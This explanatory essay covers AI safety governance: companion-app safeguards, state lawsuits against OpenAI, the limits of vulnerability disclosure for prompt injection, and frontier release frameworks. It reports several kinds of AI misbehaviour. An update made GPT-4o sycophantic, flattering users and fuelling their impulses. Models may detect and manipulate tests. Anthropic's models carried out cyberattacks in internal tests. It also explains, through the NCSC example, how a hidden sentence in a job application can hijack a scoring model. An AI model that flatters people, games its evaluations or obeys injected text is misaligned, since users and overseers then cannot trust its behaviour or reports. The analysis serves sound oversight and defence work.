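OpenAI had standard safeguards that it could improve, but some makers of AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners, lacked them. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required four companies to explain how they had protected children between July and September. It published their answers in 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

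| Service | Trust-and-safety staff | Pointed users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts |
|---|---:|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Yes |
| Chai | 6.5 | No |
| Chub AI | 0 | No |
| Nomi | 0 | No |

None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, on users giving their age truthfully, or on both. Nomi said that it had only seven employees and that they spent some time on safety, though it was nobody's dedicated job. Chub AI did not look for prompts about self-harm. Before it withdrew from Australia that October, it told some Australian users that certain content was legally restricted in their country and added, "Please use a VPN". A VPN can disguise a user's location.

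User reports were a poor guide to the problem, as they are for any private conversation. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 reports worldwide about self-harm material, Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI had no rule that mentioned self-harm, so it had no such violations to count. The companies could also say little about how well their tools worked. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, and Nomi had stopped recording them. Character.AI measured its tools in other ways, including by sampling conversations to see how common violations were. eSafety did not judge how effective any of the tools were.

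About 8 percent of Australian children aged 10 to 17, or around 200,000 children, had used an AI companion, according to a survey of 1,950 children that eSafety ran in 2026. Character.AI was the most popular service and had the most developed protections. It gave users under 18 a separate version with a more cautious model, stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour of use. But this version could protect only children who gave their real age.

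In early 2026 Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and stopped letting under-18s there chat with its characters. This went further than adding another filter, because it removed the open-ended conversations in which filters are least reliable. But children who used the characters harmlessly also lost access, and some may move to services with fewer protections. Chai ended free access in Australia and began redirecting some harmful prompts, while Nomi improved its detection of self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The companies made these changes after the regulator started asking questions.

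### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the cases and share lawyers, and that the complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight complaints do not reflect eight independent investigations. Florida had filed a similar case in June, and Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

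The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

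OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that in August the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards and parental controls. OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry, which is reasonable given what eSafety found at smaller firms. But a product with better protections than its rivals can still miss many dangerous conversations.

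OpenAI told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures describe typical users, but the lawsuits are mostly about unusual ones. The Raine complaint alleges that Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. A few users like that would barely change the average, so OpenAI would need to report separately on its heaviest users to answer the states.

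The states have not yet proved their claims. Private plaintiffs are also suing, and a California court is handling many of their cases together. OpenAI can cite its August 2025 post as evidence that it disclosed a weakness and worked on it. The states can use the same post to show that OpenAI knew by then that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, and compare it with whatever the firm told parents afterwards.

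## Do established software security processes cover attacks on AI systems?

Software firms had a routine for repairing security flaws long before generative AI. A firm that connects a language model to customers' email, files or payments may cite this routine as evidence that it can deal with attacks. Some attacks on AI systems exploit faulty code, which engineers can fix, but others exploit the way a language model reads text, and nobody yet knows how to fix that.

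### From private report to public fix

Security specialists call the routine coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually has five steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. Many firms pay outsiders for such reports through programs known as bug bounties.
2. The maintainers reproduce the flaw by making the software fail in the same way.
3. They rank it by severity, often on a scale of ten, to decide how urgent it is.
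4. They write and test a fix. If many companies depend on the software, the maintainers may send them the fix early under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date.
5. They release the fix and announce the flaw under a catalogue number, so that everyone can check whether they have installed the right repair.

Secrecy in the middle of the process matters because a fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Anyone who has not installed the fix is in more danger after the announcement than before.

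### The case for treating AI as software

Most of an AI product is ordinary software. A chatbot needs web servers, databases and a login system, and an attacker can steal conversations through a flaw in any of them without touching the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023) that AI is itself a type of software and that its makers should follow the same security practices as other software makers.

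The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another US agency, is working out what that means in detail. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of "overlays" for AI, according to *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025). An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In its launch notice, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST promised guidelines "based on existing resources and frameworks".

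Building on the existing catalogue is a sensible start, because security teams that already use it don't have to learn a new one. But it supports a weaker claim than the one firms sometimes make, since NIST is writing the overlays to adapt the general controls to weaknesses peculiar to AI. The work is also unfinished. A discussion draft from NIST (2026) dealt with predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, whereas the hardest security problem concerns models that read and write text. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* after an executive order required federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

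### Why SQL injection has a clean fix

The hardest problem is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow it as an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, a database attack that security teams have known about for nearly 30 years.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a website has a search box, and a careless programmer has written an SQL command that ends with whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types SQL, the database may run it. An attacker can use this to copy or change everything the database holds.

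Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. Because the command is already set, the database treats the text only as something to search for. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type, and a colleague can confirm the fix by reading the code.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

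A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as a single text. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning the centre published in December 2025. The tool gives a model an instruction to score a job application, followed by the application itself. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the file telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

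The tool joins the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's text into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can label the application as data, or train the model to give the recruiter's words priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow the hidden sentence, but it still might. A parameterized query, by contrast, prevents a database from running a user's input as a command.

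David C therefore thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. He had noticed that many experienced web security specialists assume the two attacks are alike, which may lead them to expect a product to block prompt injection completely. He recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is something that acts with someone else's authority and, if confused, can use it on behalf of the wrong person.

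Since a developer can't guarantee that the model will ignore a stranger's instructions, David C advises using ordinary software around the model to limit what it can do. While an assistant is reading email from strangers, for example, it should not have access to any tool that a stranger would not be allowed to use. He also advises firms to keep detailed logs, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can reveal the attack. He is wary of filters that search for suspicious phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

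Much of this advice long predates chatbots. Security teams were already restricting access and keeping logs, so a firm is right to say that its established principles help. But with AI systems, it can't assume that a reported flaw will end with a fix. Each restriction also makes an AI assistant less attractive to customers, who buy it largely for what it can do without their involvement.

David C argues from how current models work, not from a count of successful attacks, so a firm can't use his argument to estimate its own risk. A later design might separate instructions from data. He also accepts that better defenses could make attacks rarer, and a firm could show that its own have done so. His forecast is more speculative. He fears that firms are now building AI into their products the way many websites came to depend on databases, without protecting them. SQL injection attacks on those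 databases peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to change programmers' habits.

### Where the disclosure cycle strains

Established processes first run into difficulty when a firm tries to reproduce a reported flaw. Most software does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but a language model may not. For illustration, suppose an attack works on 2 percent of tries and each try is independent. An engineer who repeats the attack ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may reasonably close the report.

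It is just as hard to tell when the firm has finished. Suppose the engineer persists, and the firm retrains the model until the attack works only 0.2 percent of the time, a tenfold improvement. An attacker who tries it on 1,000 people's assistants still has about an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Security teams are used to marking a flaw as open or fixed, and neither label fits this result.

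Severity is also hard to rank, because it depends on what the model can reach. The same hidden sentence might spoil a summary in one product and send out private files in another. David C's rule is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A firm can therefore make a minor flaw serious by connecting a new tool, even if the model stays the same.

The cycle also works best when one group maintains the faulty code. Prompt injection affects language models in general, so a researcher who reports an attack to one developer may leave other developers' customers exposed. Announcing the attack publicly would warn them all, but it would also teach the attack to people who want to use it, when there may be no fix to install.

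Some serious failures may never enter the cycle. Each firm decides which flaws its bug bounty pays for, and security programs usually focus on flaws that let an intruder reach data or systems. No intruder is involved when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions or helps a teenager plan self-harm. A researcher who finds that a model reliably does either may have nowhere to report it, and may worry that the testing broke the firm's terms of use.

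Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed ways to address several of these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. Developers would accept reports about a much broader range of failures and legally protect researchers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because an attack on one firm's model often works on others.

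The proposal keeps the disclosure cycle and repairs its early steps. It would help most with failures that developers don't know about, including the harmful replies that security programs tend to exclude. Prompt injection has no fix, so better reporting would mainly give firms a more accurate picture of a risk they still have to limit in other ways.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI also affects the cycle by finding flaws in ordinary software. The largest test so far came on October 21, 2026, when the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. They had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

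These were mistakes in code, so disclosure was the right process for them, but it nearly failed at the start. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to attack it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as requiring changes from many other programmers. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that funds PHP's development, called the delay "a structural failure".

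On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP under the Patch the Planet program. Twelve days later, it reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the foundation made the fix its top priority.

The team's original ranking was reasonable on the assumption that a flaw with no known attack would probably stay that way. AI weakens that assumption by helping people find the missing attack. It also makes secrecy less reliable. If two groups can find the same flaw at the same time, a criminal group might find it too. The coincidence is less surprising, though, because Calif and OpenAI were both examining PHP that summer.

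More discoveries mean more work for the people who check them. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws, according to the PHP Foundation. It also checked over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce. The team uses AI to test reports and group similar ones, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker notes that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while reports have risen.

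### What leaked

The private part of the process lasted ten weeks, and secrecy held until almost the end. On October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. A forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo without knowing there was one, according to Tom's Hardware in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

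PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish immediately because they were still packaging the fix. Early on October 21, Chainguard, a security firm that had received the fix in advance, released software containing it. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks already under way justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up and that releasing early was wrong.

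Some attackers seem to have had a head start. The first attempts came on October 17, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Whittaker cites Amazon's finding that some attackers exploited the flaws before the embargo ended, and suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. This gives some support to Chainguard's argument, but the company's early release protected only its own customers and made the attack easier for everyone else to work out.

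### What attackers did with the flaws

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Many security specialists expected a wave of break-ins, but it did not come. By the next day the internet firm Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet (Constantin, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, 2026).

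Stronger evidence of successful attacks arrived over the following days. A researcher at the AI firm Perplexity recorded 35 of them on decoy servers he had set up to favor the attackers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no sign of widespread exploitation on October 26, the day CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. Another security firm had just withdrawn its claim that the flaws were used to break into a European government agency, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*.

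The security firm Dream reported that an attacker had broken into 25 servers, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. Traces of AI tools suggested that the attacker had used AI to help prepare the operation, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Dream's report describes a small, carefully chosen group of targets, so it is consistent with there being no mass attacks.

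Whittaker gives the embargo much of the credit for the limited damage, since large web hosts could prepare before the public knew. He also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were difficult to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of known break-ins, because the danger may have been modest, or quick patching and temporary shutdowns may have prevented something worse. Some victims may also not have noticed yet.

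The fix has not reached everyone. PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites an analysis that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions too old to receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. In late November another flaw reopened the same line of attack, even for organizations that had installed the October fixes, according to Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026).

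## Can a developer's existing release rules cover a new model or a new risk?

Security teams mostly repair products that people are already using. AI developers also have rules for deciding whether to release a model. They wrote these rules for earlier models and a short list of dangers, so with each new model they must decide whether the old tests and safeguards still fit.

### How a framework decides what to test

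Frontier safety frameworks grew out of an if-then promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer will not go ahead without certain safeguards. One of the people who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was meant to make firms work urgently on reducing risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the idea to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a danger with no precedent. A release goes through up to five steps:

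1. Staff decide whether the framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any other release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address.
2. If it does, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the firm, reads the results. It can ask for deeper work, such as testing by outside experts.
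4. If the model has reached a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough.
5. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it built for earlier releases. This is reasonable as long as someone checks that the reused safeguards work on the new model.

The decision about whether the framework covers a model matters most, because a model outside it may skip every later step. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it fine-tuned (trained further) from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that the model's abilities have grown significantly. This saves a lot of repeated work, but staff may have no reason to suspect an increase until they test for one. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its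 safety framework*, quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticized the firm for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Running the automated tests, which take few resources, on every model would address much of this objection.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, a newly released model gets its own risk analysis if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. An internal model can also require one if it could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", though it still publishes system cards for new models.

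These rules can cover a new danger when the developer has described it in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That closely matches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the April 2025 framework. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the framework's tougher safeguards. OpenAI trained it to resist harmful cyber requests and planned to watch for signs that it had broken through its safeguards.

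### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI tracks a risk under its framework if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
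- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Until April 2025, the list also included persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs. OpenAI then removed it, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the risk to three other processes: the firm's published rules for how its models should behave, its limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

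OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion failed. The most likely are severity and speed, since a propaganda campaign might damage an election over several months without killing anyone. Persuasion is also hard to measure. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, because it is difficult to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as a chemical attack.

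These are good reasons to leave persuasion out of a framework for catastrophes, but weaker reasons for OpenAI's decision to also stop assessing it before release. A test before release estimates how persuasive a model is, whereas investigators can start work only once someone is misusing it.

Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described the teams that do this work. They do much the same job as trust and safety staff at a social media firm, and also report what they learn to the teams that make the models safer. This process is better suited to an organized campaign, which may leave a pattern across many accounts, than to a single conversation in which a chatbot influences one person.

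Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organizations, made a related criticism, arguing that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. A ban on political campaigning would not protect a lonely teenager who relies too much on a chatbot. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about firms giving a risk lower priority just as their models came close to posing it. But persuasive ability is not always harmful. Goldman and Kahn cite research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

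Persuasion has since returned to one of OpenAI's lists of risks. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU's rules and a California law, therefore covers it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. It estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks and divides each into three tiers, but does neither for manipulation, so a model could become much more persuasive without crossing any threshold.

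The *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives no figures on how much manipulation OpenAI's monitoring finds or misses. The influence operations that OpenAI disrupts are evidence that its investigators can catch some campaigns, but not of what share they catch. OpenAI could estimate that share by asking outside testers to run harmless imitation campaigns without warning the investigators, then counting how many the investigators find.

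### Why GPT-4.1 had no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, the day before it published its new framework. It said the model outperformed some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly of programming. But it published no system card, and a spokesperson told reporters that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one (TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025)). When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT that May, it argued in its defense that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images or sound) and no new ways of interacting with it (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

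OpenAI may have run the tests even though it didn't publish a system card. Its reasoning also makes some sense, because a model weaker than one OpenAI has already tested is unlikely to be better at, say, designing a weapon. But "not frontier" only compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a business replacing GPT-4o, OpenAI's popular older model, with GPT-4.1 needs to know how those two differ.

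A new model may differ from an older one in ways that have little to do with ability. CyberScoop interviewed Jurinčić, a researcher whose team at the security firm SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 and needed four to five hours to write safety instructions that worked well with it. Jurinčić expected many businesses to upgrade, and one with less expertise might reuse the instructions it had written for GPT-4o. Bogen complained more broadly that OpenAI and other firms had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

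### When the EU lets one model vouch for another

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a more exact test of similarity. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer must make the comparison separately for each risk.

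The reference model must also meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the code came out, or the developer has fully assessed it, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the code assumes developers do for their own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk unacceptable.

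The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. After looking for ways in which the model could cause the harm, the developer does not reasonably foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks can be light-weight but must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
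3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. It also has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

A developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the scores and the reference model. If that model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

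If a model passes, its developer does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of its report. The developer still has to assess the model before release, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same rules, allows it to reuse any parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

GPT-4.1 is a useful example, although OpenAI released it three months before the code came out. If OpenAI wanted to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o for the risk of cyberattacks, GPT-4o could probably serve as the reference model. OpenAI built GPT-4o, had it on the market before the code came out, and wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks.

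| Condition | GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4o | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different way to cause harm | OpenAI reported no new modalities or ways of interacting | Probably |
| No higher scores on relevant benchmarks | GPT-4.1 was better at programming, which attackers also need | Not without more evidence |
| No known difference likely to increase the risk | Businesses may need new safety instructions | Unclear |

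The benchmarks would probably decide the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o solves 30 percent of the tasks in a hacking test and that the margin of error is two points. If GPT-4.1 solved 31 percent, it would pass. If it solved 45 percent, OpenAI would have to argue that solving 50 percent more tasks was a minor increase, and failing even one benchmark would require outside evaluation.

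OpenAI could also pick a stronger reference model, such as o1, which it counted as a frontier model. That would make the benchmarks easier for GPT-4.1 to pass. But o1 is a reasoning model, so OpenAI would have to explain more design differences.

The code therefore requires a developer to look for new ways a model could cause harm and to run current tests, which is much more than stating that the model is not at the frontier. But a developer that passes does not have to publish the results, so the public might learn no more than it did about GPT-4.1.

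Comparisons like this can also allow risk to grow gradually, a problem that regulators know from medical devices. If a developer compared each model with the previous one and disregarded a 2 percent rise in its score each time, the tenth update would score about 22 percent higher than the original. The code seems to guard against this by requiring that any reference model released after the code has completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped some steps could not serve as the reference for the next one. However, reference models from before the code do not need a full assessment, so a weakness that nobody found in one of them could carry over into its successors.

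### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a review that included several kinds of test.

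The model generally did well on automated tests of skills such as math, coding and chat, and on tests of its behavior. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

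Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Managers released the model because its test results were good, despite a few experts' unease. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

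The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. For the update, OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its A/B tests compare models using the same kind of ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well. OpenAI thinks the training on ratings and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it individually, but the problem seems to have come from combining them.

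OpenAI's monitoring after the launch worked much better. By Sunday, two days after the release, staff could see something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a problem lasting a few days could reach a great many people. Restoring the old model could not undo what any of them had already done on the new model's advice.

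The EU's similarity test might also have missed the problem. The update did well on the tests OpenAI ran, and OpenAI did not know the model's tendencies had changed because it had not measured them. A careful reviewer might still have treated the testers' unease as reasonable grounds for concern.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would block a launch over problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it would let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

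This lesson is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI's framework treats updates. The framework covers an incremental update if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly, but GPT-4o became riskier because its manner became more sycophantic. Sycophancy was never on the framework's list of risks, and a framework meant to prevent mass casualties need not include it. The ordinary launch review should have caught the problem but had no test for it.

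### What earlier models can show about newer ones

A developer can also argue from experience. If people have used its earlier models for millions of tasks without a disaster, and it built the new model in much the same way, the new one will probably behave similarly.

A model's clean record is evidence that it rarely commits sabotage. Suppose it completes 100,000 tasks without sabotaging any. If the tasks are independent and someone would have noticed any sabotage, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. But the estimate applies only to that model doing those tasks. A newer model may be capable of sabotage that its predecessor was not, and its users may give it access to much more.

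OpenAI accepts part of this objection in a footnote to its framework. It writes that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. In the same document, OpenAI says it had until then been confident that its models were safe to release because their abilities were limited. Less than a year and a half later, when OpenAI announced what Astra could do, that argument no longer held for cyberattacks.

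Anthropic faces the same problem with misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Its scaling policy focuses most on sabotage by systems that have wide access to sensitive work, including the training and testing of later models. The policy lets a developer start with a fairly simple argument that its models can't do this. As that becomes harder to show, the developer needs evidence that its models don't tend to deceive people, limits on what the models can do, and monitoring of their behavior. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so an earlier model's good behavior is much weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being watched.

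By February 2026, Anthropic was also finding it hard to rule out that its models had become good enough at AI research to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the relevant threshold, but wrote that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgment alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

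In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic analyzed misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, 2026). It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In one of them, which Anthropic had disclosed in June, three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026).

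Raising the rating from "very low" to "low" was right, because a developer that counts years of good behavior in its models' favor should also count incidents against them. But the change gives readers little idea of how much the incidents mattered. In another report under the same policy, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so its risk estimate can rise while the label stays the same.

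Trends in test scores can also mislead. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, then scored 62.8 percent. The two earlier scores alone gave little reason to expect such a jump.

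Some tests have become too easy to be useful. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated. This means that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. If an old and a new model both score nearly 100 percent, a developer can truthfully report that the new one did no better, even if it is far more capable.

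Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in the other evidence a developer uses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it recommended a larger sample and more precise answer options for Anthropic's surveys of how its staff use its models. It also said AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all the work itself.

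A developer may have a well-tested safeguard but fail to run it everywhere it is needed. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The August report disclosed that the filters had not been running on contractors' chats with its models until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considers this more serious than the new misalignment rating. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months. During that time, it could have truthfully said that it had filters against this danger, but it would have been wrong to assume that they covered all its models' conversations.

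### Five versions of a policy in five months

Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. Some changes were small. The April 2 version mainly clarified wording, including the definition of the threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

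The February rewrite went much further. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates the steps it plans to take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations by itself. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting these limits is better than keeping promises the firm would not follow in practice. GovAI welcomes the new Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and fears that other firms will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

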